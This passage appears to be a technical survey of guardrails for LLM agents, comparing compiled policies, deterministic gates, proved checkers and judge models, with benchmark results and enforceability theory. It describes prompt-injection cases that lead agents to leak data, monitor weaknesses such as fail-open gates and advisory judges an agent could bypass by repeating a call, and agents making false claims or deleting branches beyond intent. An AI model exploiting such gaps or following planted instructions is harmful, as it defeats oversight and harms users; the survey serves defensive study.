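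A language model is also used at run time to extract the policy function's arguments, such as a list of recipients, from the agent's inputs and outputs, because that data may be unstructured. If the model misses a recipient, the function will evaluate an incomplete list, and its result may be wrong even though the function has been proved correct.

In its own tests on a benchmark of attacks against agents, VeriGuard cut the average attack success rate from 52% to zero with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the underlying model. On questions about intensive-care records, where each user's role determines which data they may see, it made the right decision every time. These results are little evidence of the proof's value, because when the researchers added the components one at a time, attack success reached zero before the formal verification step. A plain judge, which received the same information and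 decided whether the action complied, also stopped every attack. But agents completed more of their legitimate tasks with VeriGuard, 63% against 40% with the judge.

### Compiled policy

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, restrict the model much more tightly. Their compiler lets a model propose rules, but only from a fixed vocabulary of conditions that a person has prepared, each with ordinary code to evaluate it. Compilation has four steps:

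1. A program splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A model reads the clauses and proposes rules of the form "block these tools when this condition holds". It does this five times, and the compiler later keeps the rules that win a majority vote.
3. A program checks whether each proposed rule could work, and repairs or rejects it if not.
4. A program writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

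The third step was essential. The model turned the retail instruction to authenticate the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have started. Other rules required the customer's approval just to look up a flight's status, or depended on an argument that the tool did not have. The compiler repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones for such structural defects. In a separate trial without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

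These checks are weaker than a proof. They establish that each rule names real tools and that its condition can change, but they don't guarantee that two rules will never block each other, and they can't establish that a rule means the same thing as the policy sentence it encodes. At run time, the gate needs no model to reach a verdict. It evaluates each call in microseconds and uses only tool results and the user's own messages as facts, so an agent's claim that the customer has agreed doesn't affect the verdict.

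A rule can pass every structural check and still be wrong. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time agents should send them. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations through the gate, where the rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had otherwise succeeded.

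The other error survived. The compiler attached the airline's policy that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" to the tool that updates a reservation's flights. Customers also need that tool to upgrade their cabin, which the policy allows even for basic economy, so the gate refused some legitimate upgrades. Yu and colleagues had written their own airline rules by hand for comparison, but these contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not expose it.

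On the airline benchmark, the share of state-changing calls that violated the policy fell from 66.3% without the gate to 2.6% with it. On the retail benchmark, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. These figures count only violations of the clauses in the hand-written comparison rules. The retail rate with the gate was initially measured at 3.3%, before an audit found that the hand-written rules had missed some improper refunds and pointless exchanges. The compiled rules had missed them too. If the compiler misses a clause, the gate does not enforce it, and there is no warning at run time that the clause is missing.

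Compilation saves people from writing each rule, but someone still has to build the vocabulary (34 conditions for the three customer-service domains). A check like the daily cap on transfers is surely easier to write by hand. The compiler makes more sense for a long policy that changes often.

### When the policy itself is wrong

All of these methods are designed to follow the written policy faithfully, so they preserve its mistakes. Yu and colleagues wrote a short policy for a travel assistant that prohibited sending passport or card details to any address the user had not named. In one test, a planted instruction made the agent email those details to an address the user had named for a different purpose. The gate let the email through, as any correct implementation of the rule would have. Their policy for a workplace messaging assistant was too strict. It allowed the assistant to act only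 on targets the user had named, although much of the job was following up links and channels found in other people's messages. The compiled rules stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 90.5% to 14.3%.

*ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based system for agents, says that "determinism is not the same as correctness". It recommends testing rules against scenarios that someone else has written, and deliberately altering rules to check whether the tests detect the changes.

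Translating a rule back into English can help catch misreadings. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model restates each extracted rule as a sentence and compares it with the original. A person reviews the flagged rules before enforcement begins. This could well have caught the error in the telecom rule, since the restatement would have contradicted its source, but not the gap in the travel policy, where the rule matched the original sentence. To find a gap like that, someone who knows the business has to read the policy and ask what it permits.

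### The checks in existing agent code

Few agents in use have anything as systematic as VeriGuard or NOMOS. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 40 popular open-source agents and found 496 places where the program calls a language model and acts on the reply. At each one, they compared the checks in the code with those the task required. Their study uses "before" and "after" relative to the model call, so an "after" check tests the model's reply and may still run before any tool does.

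It was hard to decide what a program should check without being influenced by what it already checks. One AI agent therefore described the purpose of each call without mentioning how the code handled it. A second agent, which never saw the code, worked out the necessary constraints from that description. Other agents extracted the constraints the code enforced and compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked the steps, in full or by sample, and made 17,428 judgments in all.

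At 82% of the call sites, the code had checks both before and after the call. Only 5.3% satisfied every constraint the task required, and the rate was barely higher, at 5.8%, for call sites whose output controlled what the program did next. Across all sites, 63% of the required constraints were not fully met, usually because an existing check covered only certain values or paths. Programs tended to check a reply's format but not whether its content was acceptable, for example whether the model had been offered the tool it chose.

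Of the constraints that developers had placed in the prompt, 67% had no code to verify them, including 268 that code could easily have checked. For example, one trading agent is instructed to give at most eight market indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

The list of required constraints is a reconstruction, and other analysts would write a somewhat different one. Half of the agents write software or do research, and only a few work in finance. The researchers' own screening also ruled out 83% of the gaps as security threats. Still, the figures are a good reason not to judge a guardrail layer by its number of checks.

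Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, had an optional gate that used a model to check whether a proposed tool call complied with a security policy. If the request failed, or the reply was empty or unreadable, the gate returned "allow". Two later guards would have blocked the call if the gate had reported an error, but it reported these failures as approvals.

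## Pre-condition checks: fixed rules applied first

A pre-condition check decides on a proposed call before any model judges what the call means. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define such a gate as a function:

$$g(\text{tool name},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{recorded state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow},\ \text{reject}\}.$$

The same inputs always give the same verdict. The gate may read the recorded state, such as a booking database, but may not change it, and it never calls a model. A layer usually has several gates:

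```
for each gate, in order:
    if the gate rejects the call:
        send the agent the reason, and stop
pass the call on
```

In Reddy and colleagues' system, the tool runs once a call passes every gate. In a layer with a judge, a call that needs semantic evaluation would go to the judge next. Any gate can stop a call and none changes the state, so the order of the gates affects only which reason for rejection the agent receives.

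Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open when they crash, so that a bug doesn't block legitimate work. In the payments assistant, a badly formatted date could therefore crash the gate and disable the daily cap.

The gate needs the recorded state because the call often contains too little information to check. An airline's cancellation tool may take only a ticket number, while the customer's right to cancel depends on the fare, the time of booking, any insurance, and whether they have already flown part of the trip. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a call seems appropriate in the conversation but breaks a rule that depends on facts the model never received. An agent can't reliably avoid such a violation by reasoning more carefully.

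Many studies of these gates use τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Its airline policy states twice that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules itself, according to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026). Without a gate, the agent in that study made extra changes or used wrong arguments in 54 of 100 runs. One of the gate's refusals blocked a flight change on a basic economy booking, which the policy forbids. The policy would have permitted the same change after a cabin upgrade, which the benchmark's own solution makes first.

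### Kinds of fixed check

Hong and colleagues list six kinds of check that ordinary code can perform. Five of them can stop a call, and the other, a fixed message after an action, controls what the customer reads.

**Argument and ownership checks** compare the values in a call with those the rules allow. For example, a check can compare a customer's identity with a ticket's owner, or permit email only to a single named address. On τ²-bench, LEANGUARD, the checker built by Sankar and colleagues, stopped 1,702 calls. Of these, 268 involved an order, booking or account that did not belong to the customer.

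**Schema checks** reject calls that name an unknown tool, omit a required field or contain a malformed value. LEANGUARD's simple checks of this kind stopped 534 calls to tools that the policy gave the agent no permission to use. Nearly all came from telecom agents trying to operate the customer's own phone.

**Order checks** require one step before another, such as reading a booking before changing it. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, write these rules as regular expressions, a notation programmers normally use to search text. The pattern `read_inbox . send_email` allows an email only after the agent has read the inbox. A pattern can also limit a later step to data from an earlier one. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions, and may then send only a listed amount to a listed sender. A rule that allowed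 both tools without this limit would let a hijacked agent send any amount to anyone.

**Information-flow checks** depend on where the contents of a call came from. An airline might keep other passengers' details from reaching the agent, or a bank might block an outgoing email that draws on a confidential file.

With **confirmation enforced by code**, software rather than the agent asks the customer to approve an action. LEANGUARD's host software builds the request from the exact action and its arguments, and the customer answers on a separate screen. LEANGUARD blocked 338 changes that lacked a valid confirmation. In the experiments, however, a model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded a confirmation incorrectly. LEANGUARD's proofs do not cover the step from conversation to recorded consent.

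### The daily cap at work

Suppose the payments assistant has already sent a supplier 7,000 dollars today. The cap is 10,000, and two more requests arrive.

| Request | Total before | Total if allowed | Verdict | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7,000 | 9,500 | Allow | 9,500 |
| 600 | 9,500 | 10,100 | Reject | 9,500 |

A per-transfer limit alone can't reproduce these verdicts, because any limit low enough to stop the transfer of 600 would also have stopped the one of 2,500. A limit of 2,500 would allow both and let the assistant send another 2,500 every few minutes all day.

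*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two types of limit for this reason. In its example, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

RATION decides whether to allow a call by adding its amount to a stored total, but updates that total only after the call has run. This works if calls run one at a time. Two simultaneous requests could both pass against the old total, even if together they exceed the limit. A broker's check that ignores outstanding orders has the same flaw. LEANGUARD avoids it by reserving the amount before the tool runs.

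Du and colleagues also set limits that aren't written in any policy. They record how many calls, changes and tokens (the units of text a model processes) an agent uses on harmless tasks of the same type, and set each threshold at the 95th percentile. Roughly one harmless run in twenty would exceed such a threshold, so RATION pauses the agent and asks it to reconsider rather than prohibiting the action. It also raises the threshold by half, so a persistent agent can continue. On the hardest of four benchmarks, the explicit limits and these thresholds together reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%.

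### Rules that depend on earlier events

The cap needs only a single number per recipient and day, but other rules need a record of what happened earlier and which events influenced which. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that keeps this record as a graph. Each message, tool call and result is a point in the graph, with a line to every later event it may have influenced. FORGE treats everything the model writes as depending on all of the conversation history it received. This can add unnecessary lines, which make FORGE too strict, but a missing line could hide a violation.

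In their main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, then an internal file, and proposes the email. FORGE blocks it with a rule in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
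```

The rule blocks action `a` if it sends something outside and its history includes both untrusted content and sensitive data. Other rules pass the "tainted" and "secret" labels along the edges of the graph. The agent may read either file and may email outsiders about harmless matters, because only the combination violates the policy.

Before each action, FORGE takes four steps:

1. It holds the call and finds the message that produced it.
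2. It waits until the rule engine has everything in the graph that could have influenced that message.
3. It gathers facts about the action, the authenticated user and the relevant history.
4. It evaluates the rules. A denial overrides any permission, and if the rules produce neither, the operator's default applies.

Evaluating the rules always ends with a definite answer. With 32 agents running at once on airline tasks, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds on the server.

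In a small test with GPT-4.1-mini, the agent leaked the secret data in all five trials when only its prompt forbade this, and in none with FORGE. It sent the harmless email every time in both conditions.

A test in medicine used a group of agents that look for links between drugs and health outcomes. An agent must get a supervisor's approval before reading the FDA's drug labels, and approval from an earlier session does not count. Without enforcement, agents read labels without approval 40 times in 15 trials. FORGE prevented every unapproved read by blocking 40 attempts, after which the agents asked for approval and tried again. The system answered correctly in all 15 trials with or without FORGE, but FORGE raised the average cost per trial from 5.9 to 7.1 cents.

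Like LEANGUARD's, FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts it uses are accurate.

### Trusted evidence and a proved decision

LEANGUARD addresses the second of FORGE's conditions by restricting what can count as a fact. It treats the agent's call as untrusted data, takes a snapshot of the company's records, and derives the facts for the decision from that snapshot and its log of earlier events. A note in a tool's output saying that the customer has approved an exchange therefore can't change the recorded approval.

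A LEANGUARD policy contains permits, requirements and forbids. Leaving out the rules that do not apply to the call, the decision is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{allow} \iff{}& \text{at least one permit holds} \\
&\wedge\ \text{every requirement holds} \\
&\wedge\ \text{no forbid holds} \\
&\wedge\ \text{no rule produces an error}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line covers a common programming mistake. Suppose a rule allows a refund if the order is "not already refunded", and the order's status is missing. A carelessly written program could treat the missing value as "not refunded" and allow a second refund. LEANGUARD treats the missing value as an error and blocks the call.

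Rules can also require that a condition held at the previous relevant event, that something has happened at least once, or that a condition has held continuously since some event. Each requirement can apply to a specific customer or order, so that reading one order does not satisfy a requirement to read another.

LEANGUARD is written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A separate definition gives the meaning of each policy formula, and proofs show that the program's verdict matches that meaning for every possible history. Lean checks these proofs when an engineer builds the policy, so individual calls need no new proof. As with VeriGuard, the proofs cover the program but not the choice of rules. A model drafted the 45 rules for the three τ²-bench domains, and people corrected them.

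Agents completed slightly fewer tasks when LEANGUARD enforced the rules. Across five models on τ²-bench, completion fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop was larger in retail, from 73.9% to 66.0%. These figures are for the version that returns the failed rule and a suggested next step to the agent. When LEANGUARD returned only a notice that the call had not run, overall completion dropped to 68.9%, a statistically significant decrease, and agents made 983 blocked calls, compared with 719 when they received an explanation.

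On DTap, a second benchmark that tests agents against deliberate attacks, LEANGUARD reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had let the agents read records but not change anything, so many ordinary tasks were impossible. Telecom is a fairer test because its ordinary tasks rarely require changes. There, the completion rate for ordinary tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. LEANGUARD admitted no call that changed anything in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded across the benchmark. The harm was in what the agent told the user, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis.

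### Which rules a gate can enforce

Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such monitors, which watch a program's steps and stop it before a violation, can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and any violation must become certain after a finite number of steps, whatever happens next. Basin (2012) notes that access rules that depend on history are safety properties.

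Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows sending, and moves to "file read" at the first read. From then on, it rejects every attempt to send.

That rule blocks some harmless messages as well as leaks. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. A monitor observes only the run that happens, so it can prevent leaks only by enforcing a rule stricter than secrecy requires.

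Palumbo and colleagues measured how such rules affect an agent's ability to complete harmless tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in tool outputs. A GPT-4o agent whose only defence was having the user's request repeated to it completed 83.7% of harmless tasks, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. A strict rule prohibited consequential calls once the agent had read untrusted content. It reduced successful attacks to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of harmless tasks. A finer rule checked whether the user had requested the action and where its target came from. Under this rule, the agent completed 62.5% of harmless tasks, and 0.9% of attacks succeeded.

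Ray adapts Schneider's result to agents, whose actions contain data such as amounts and addresses and often can't be undone. Ray requires a gate to be sound, meaning that the committed actions never violate the policy, whatever the agent proposes. A gate that blocks everything is sound, but it fails Ray's second requirement, transparency, which means that the gate never blocks or alters anything while the agent's proposals comply.

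Let $P$ be a policy that at least one sequence of actions satisfies, and let $\mathrm{Good}(P)$ be the finite histories that do not yet violate it. Let $\Pi$ be the facts the gate can look up, which the theorem assumes are correct, and $\mathcal{T}$ the tests it can apply to data, such as comparing two amounts. $\mathrm{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi]$ is then everything that a gate with a certain kind of memory can recognise: a fixed number of states and stored values, plus counters, including a separate one for each recipient or other key. Ray's first theorem is

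$$P \text{ is enforceable} \iff P \text{ is a safety property and } \mathrm{Good}(P) \in \mathrm{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi].$$

A gate with reliable facts can enforce a rule if and only if every violation of that rule appears in a finite history that the gate has enough memory to recognise.

One half of the proof constructs the gate, which tracks the history and refuses any action that would take that history outside $\mathrm{Good}(P)$. The other half shows that a gate can't be both transparent and sound if some violation never becomes certain at any finite point. Each step towards such a violation could also be a step in a compliant sequence, so a transparent gate has to allow every step, and therefore the entire violation.

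The daily cap meets both conditions because a transfer that breaks it does so immediately, and one counter per recipient per day is enough to detect this. The theorem would cover the privacy rule only if "this message contains personal data" were a reliable fact in $\Pi$, and a fallible judge can't supply one.

### "Every payment is later confirmed"

Ray gives this rule as one that no such gate can enforce. Suppose the assistant proposes a payment. If the gate blocks the payment, it may have blocked an assistant that was about to confirm, so the gate is not transparent. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the money is gone and the rule is broken. Yet the violation never becomes certain, because the confirmation could still arrive later. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation came would enforce the rule, but only where the payment can wait.

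Adding a 24-hour deadline makes the violation visible at a definite time, but a gate still can't prevent it, because there is no call to reject when the deadline passes.

A bank could instead adopt the rule "make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". A second payment would then definitely violate the rule, so a gate could block it, and at most one payment could remain unconfirmed. LEANGUARD's policy for DTap similarly requires that no earlier operation be unresolved.

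The same limit applies when an agent fails to act. Tiffany and colleagues point out that a planted instruction may cause an agent to stop working without making any forbidden call. A gate that blocks a medical agent from sending a test result to the wrong patient can't make the agent send it to the right one.

More memory also makes a policy harder to check in advance. Ray proves that if a rule language has two counters that can go up or down, and its rules can test whether each is zero, no program can always determine whether a policy will ever block anything. A program can determine this for a restricted language whose counters only go up, and that language still covers caps, quotas and revocation. This is a reason to keep a policy language simple, even when a richer one would be more convenient.

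### The experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-5

Hong and colleagues tested how often agents break enforceable rules without gates, and whether gates prevent them from finishing their work. They used the airline, in-car and medical benchmarks from their study of enforceable requirements. GPT-5 ran all three sets of tasks, and GPT-4o ran only the airline set. A language model played the user. Both with and without gates, every agent had the full policy in its instructions.

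One version of the medical agent without gates could send general web requests to the records system, as in the original benchmark, and the other had eight specific tools. The gated agent had the same eight tools, with checks for 23 requirements. The researchers also wrote medical tasks in which the user tries to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule, and sampled 50 of them.

To count violations without gates, the researchers ran the same checks but only recorded what the checks would have blocked. When a check needed an extra argument, such as the customer's identity, the researchers paused the run, asked the model to repeat its call with that argument, and then resumed from the original call.

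| Tasks | Model | Number of tasks | Violation without gates | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car | GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, eight tools | GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical, web requests | GPT-5 | 300 | 39% | 64% | 67% |
| Medical, manipulative user, eight tools | GPT-5 | 50 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |
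| Medical, manipulative user, web requests | GPT-5 | 50 | 78% | Not measured | Not measured |

Without gates, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the setting. These rates are approximate because the researchers counted a violation when the model could not supply the extra argument, which may overstate the rate, and they could not classify another 10% of GPT-5's airline runs.

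The researchers report zero violations in every setting with gates. This result follows from the design rather than from measurement, because the gates reject every call that the checks define as a violation. If a check misstates a rule, the count will still be zero, and the Cedar translation did expose gaps in the medical checks. The count also excludes violations of requirements that code cannot enforce.

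The in-car benchmark is a partly independent measure because it has its own score for whether the agent followed the policy throughout a task. That score rose from 83% to 97% with gates, but it relies partly on a language model's judgment, so it has errors of its own.

Task success rose in every comparison, but the gain was statistically significant only for the in-car agent and for the medical agent when compared with the version that had the same eight tools. The airline gains could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a rejection helps because it explains the problem and lets the agent try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

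Other τ²-bench studies support a gain on airline tasks but not on retail tasks. With FORGE, average success across three leading models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks, but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. Yu and colleagues found an increase from 39.2% to 47.6% on airline tasks and no significant change on retail tasks. Reddy and colleagues also found an airline gain, and they note that the retail tools already check many of their own preconditions.

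Part of the airline gain comes from how the benchmark defines success, which is by comparing the final database with the correct one. Some simulated customers ask for things the policy prohibits, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and an agent can pass those tasks only if the forbidden change never happens. A gate that blocks these changes can therefore raise the success rate without helping any customer get what they asked for.

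## Semantic evaluation: a model judges what the action means

When the payments assistant proposes its email to the new supplier, the fixed checks can determine everything except whether the message contains personal data. A judge model has to read the message to determine that.

### What the judge reads and returns

A judge can receive the policy text, the proposed call with its arguments, the conversation so far, and the results of earlier tool calls. For the supplier email, the policy text is the privacy rule, the call contains the message, and the conversation shows what the user asked for. The tool results might include a tenant's file, from which the assistant copied a sentence about dialysis.

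The judge's output can be a score, a verdict, a reason, or some combination. Ray's judges rate how likely the action is to violate a policy, using a whole number from 0 to 100. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a judge that returns a verdict and a reason. It runs before every tool call that would change the company's records. It reads the pending call, the policy, a checklist for that tool, and the conversation, including tool results. It marks each checklist item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it tells the agent why in one to three sentences, for example that the agent has not yet offered the customer insurance.

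The judge needs to see the conversation because the same call can be right after one exchange and wrong after another. A booking call has the same arguments whether the customer said yes or was never asked. A gate that checks only the call has to treat both cases alike, so it will get one of them wrong.

Of the 43 requirements that Kang and colleagues found in τ²-bench's airline policy, 29 depend on the conversation or on an earlier tool result. Hong and colleagues judged that fixed code could enforce 82% of their list of airline requirements. These findings seem to conflict because the two groups assumed different things about what the code can read. Ten of the 29 depend only on earlier tool results, such as whether the customer has already flown part of the trip, and a fixed check with access to the booking database can look those up. For confirmations, Hong and colleagues had software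 ask the customer directly, so the code doesn't have to interpret the conversation.

When Kang and colleagues removed the dialogue from the judge's prompt, the agent's success rate on tasks that required a change fell from 26% to zero. On tasks where the agent should refuse, success rose from 96% to 99%. Measuring only refusals would therefore make a judge look very safe even if it had no way to check whether the customer agreed.

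### Trained classifiers and prompted judges

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) sorts the guardrails in use into three forms. Some are small models trained to detect one kind of content, such as planted instructions. They are fast and cheap to run, but a new policy requires new labelled examples and more training. Others are language models trained for safety, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which apply a fixed list of harm categories. The rest are general-purpose models that receive the policy in a prompt. An operator can change a prompted judge in a minute, but small changes in wording can also unintentionally change its verdicts.

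A fixed list of harms may have little to do with the policy being enforced. When Ray used Llama Guard 3 to judge 60 agent actions, the model missed 15% of the violations and blocked 9% of the compliant actions. On a set of instructions from AgentDojo, it missed 46% and had a false-block rate of 10%. An instruction to send money to an attacker's account may contain nothing that a harmful-content filter would recognise.

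The most widely used judge of agents' actions may be the one in Claude Code, a coding agent. Anthropic had logged incidents in which the agent did more than its user intended, such as deleting remote branches after misreading an instruction. In "auto mode", a model-based classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic made this mode the default on four subscription plans, except for users who had chosen another default (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Anthropic calls the judge a classifier, but users can adjust its rules, as they can with a prompted judge.

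PolicyGuard is a prompted judge. Kang and colleagues tested it on the 50 airline tasks with three agents, each judged by a separate instance of the same model, and counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. The share solved rose from 46% to 58% with GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT 5.4, the entire net gain came from tasks where the agent should refuse, while the share solved stayed at 19% on tasks that required a change. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own proposed calls using the same policy and checklist, the share solved rose only to 50%, so review by a separate instance seems to help even when the model is the same.

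The judge sometimes approved invalid actions and blocked valid ones. It once accepted the agent's false claim that a gift card with a 200-dollar balance covered a 192-dollar fare difference, and another time accepted a false claim that a certain flight existed. The booking system rejected both calls. In another case, a customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the judge blocked the change because the reply was not the single word "yes". The agent solved that task in all four attempts without the judge, but in only one of four with it.

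Some errors may also come from the checklist, which a model wrote from the policy. The researchers compared the two by hand and found that the checklist omitted one rule and allowed three free bags instead of four. The judge also has the original policy, so it could detect these discrepancies, but it may not.

Code could have caught the gift-card error. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a system in which compiled functions compute dates, amounts and counts from the tool records. The judge answers fixed yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the user requested this action. It assigns a probability to each answer and writes no explanation.

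JevAct treats an answer as "no" only if the judge gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. If the judge puts the probability that the customer agreed at 10%, the call still goes through. The 5% is therefore a limit on the judge's estimate, not the share of violations it misses. JevAct also discards a question if, during development, the judge confidently reported a violation for more than one in ten calls to the tool concerned. This removes questions the judge can't answer well from the evidence, but it could also remove a rule that agents often break. After two rejected attempts, the agent's next proposal runs without a check. All eight agents tested on telecom tasks succeeded more consistently with JevAct, by an average of 17 percentage points, while the airline results were mixed.

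### Following a whole procedure

PolicyGuard and JevAct's check on changes both run only after the agent proposes an action. Some violations happen earlier or involve no tool call. For example, a telecom agent that troubleshoots a phone must diagnose, instruct and verify in a set order, but the customer changes the settings. If the agent skips a step, there may be no tool call for a judge to examine.

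Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, extend their judge to cover the procedure. Before deployment, a model compiles the policy into a graph. Each node is a step, such as identifying the customer or running a diagnostic, with a condition that shows when the step is complete. During the conversation, the judge runs before each of the agent's replies to the user:

1. It matches the customer's open requests with the ones already on record.
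2. For each request, it starts at the node where it stopped last time.
3. It moves forward through every node whose condition the conversation and tool results satisfy.
4. At the first unsatisfied node it stops, and tells the agent what that step requires.

Ordinary code stores the position between turns, so progress does not depend on a model's memory of the conversation.

The table gives the share of tasks that a GPT 5.4 agent solved in all four attempts.

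| Domain | Tasks | No judge | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Retail | 114 | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telecom | 114 | 19% | 20% | 61% |

The telecom result is unsurprising, because about 54% of the telecom requirements prescribe an order of steps, compared with roughly 5% for the airline and 4% for retail. The system needed both the graph and the separate judge. On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, the full system solved 68%, compared with 35% for a judge with the policy text in place of the graph and 33% for an agent with the graph in its prompt but no judge.

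PolicyGuide is better at helping agents complete tasks than at making them refuse. Of the 24 airline tasks where the agent should refuse, PolicyGuard succeeded in every attempt on all 24, and PolicyGuide did so on 22. PolicyGuide is also advisory. It intercepts the first unauthorised change after each user message, then stops intercepting until the next message, so an agent could ignore the advice and immediately repeat the call successfully. That may be tolerable if the agent is only forgetful, but an operator would want a gate that keeps blocking unauthorised calls to the `transfer` tool.

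### Misses, false blocks and the threshold

With a judge that returns a score $s$, the layer blocks an action when $s$ reaches a threshold $\theta$. The two error rates are then

$$\text{miss rate} = \Pr(s < \theta \mid \text{violating}), \qquad \text{false-block rate} = \Pr(s \ge \theta \mid \text{compliant}).$$

Lowering $\theta$ reduces misses but increases false blocks. For any given miss rate, the lowest possible false-block rate depends on the information in the judge's score. Ray notes that processing the same score cannot lower that rate at the same miss rate, so an operator who dislikes every available tradeoff needs a better judge or one that reads more input.

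The miss rate is a share of the proposals that violate the policy, and the false-block rate is a share of those that comply. These two groups are usually very unequal in size. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 violate the policy, and the judge has a 5% miss rate and a 10% false-block rate.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Compliant | 98 | 882 | 980 |

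The gate blocks 19 violations and 98 compliant actions. If every block goes to a human reviewer, about five in six of the cases they review will be compliant. For at least half the blocks to be correct at the same miss rate, the false-block rate would have to fall below 2%.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. This judge is right on 901 of the 1,000 proposals, but a gate that allowed everything would be right on 980.

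Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code shows the same tradeoff with real traffic. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), its first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Applied to the 1,000 proposals above, the full classifier would wrongly block about 4 actions instead of 98, and would miss about 3 violations instead of 1. Many people would accept that tradeoff for a coding tool they leave running, but a bank might not. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

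Errors also accumulate over a task. If an agent takes $H$ violating steps, and the judge misses each one independently with probability $b$, the chance of at least one miss is

$$1 - (1 - b)^H.$$

With $b = 0.05$ and $H = 10$, this is 40%. False blocks add up in the same way. At a 10% false-block rate, an agent that takes ten compliant steps has a 65% chance of being blocked at least once.

The formula depends heavily on the misses being independent. If the judge has a blind spot and the agent keeps repeating the same disclosure, the judge will tend to miss all ten or none, and the chance of at least one miss could be as low as 5%. If the misses never coincide, it could be as high as 50%. Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Ray ran 389 attack scenarios with and without one judge. The judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only when it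 was present, apparently because a block led the agent to take different actions.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

An operator could choose a threshold by trying a few values and looking at the errors. Conformal calibration is a more principled method, which sets the threshold from the scores of known violations so that the average miss rate stays within a chosen target. Ray's version for a single decision works as follows:

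1. Collect $n$ actions that are known to violate the rule, and have the judge score each one.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a target miss rate $\delta$, compute $k = \lfloor (n+1)\,\delta \rfloor$, which means rounding down to a whole number.
4. Use the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold. If $k$ is zero, block everything.

Suppose the operator of the payments assistant has 19 emails that disclose personal data, and the judge's three lowest scores for them are 22, 35 and 41. For a target of 10%, $k$ is $20 \times 0.1 = 2$, so the threshold is the second-lowest score, 35. A new email that discloses personal data gets through only if it scores below 35.

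The guarantee comes from counting. Put the new email together with the 19 old ones. If it is the same sort of email as the others, it is equally likely to have any of the 20 places in the ranking. It gets through only if it ranks lowest or second lowest, which has a probability of 2 in 20. In general,

$$\Pr(\text{miss}) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \delta.$$

Nothing in this argument requires the judge to be good. A useless judge can also meet the target, but only by blocking nearly everything.

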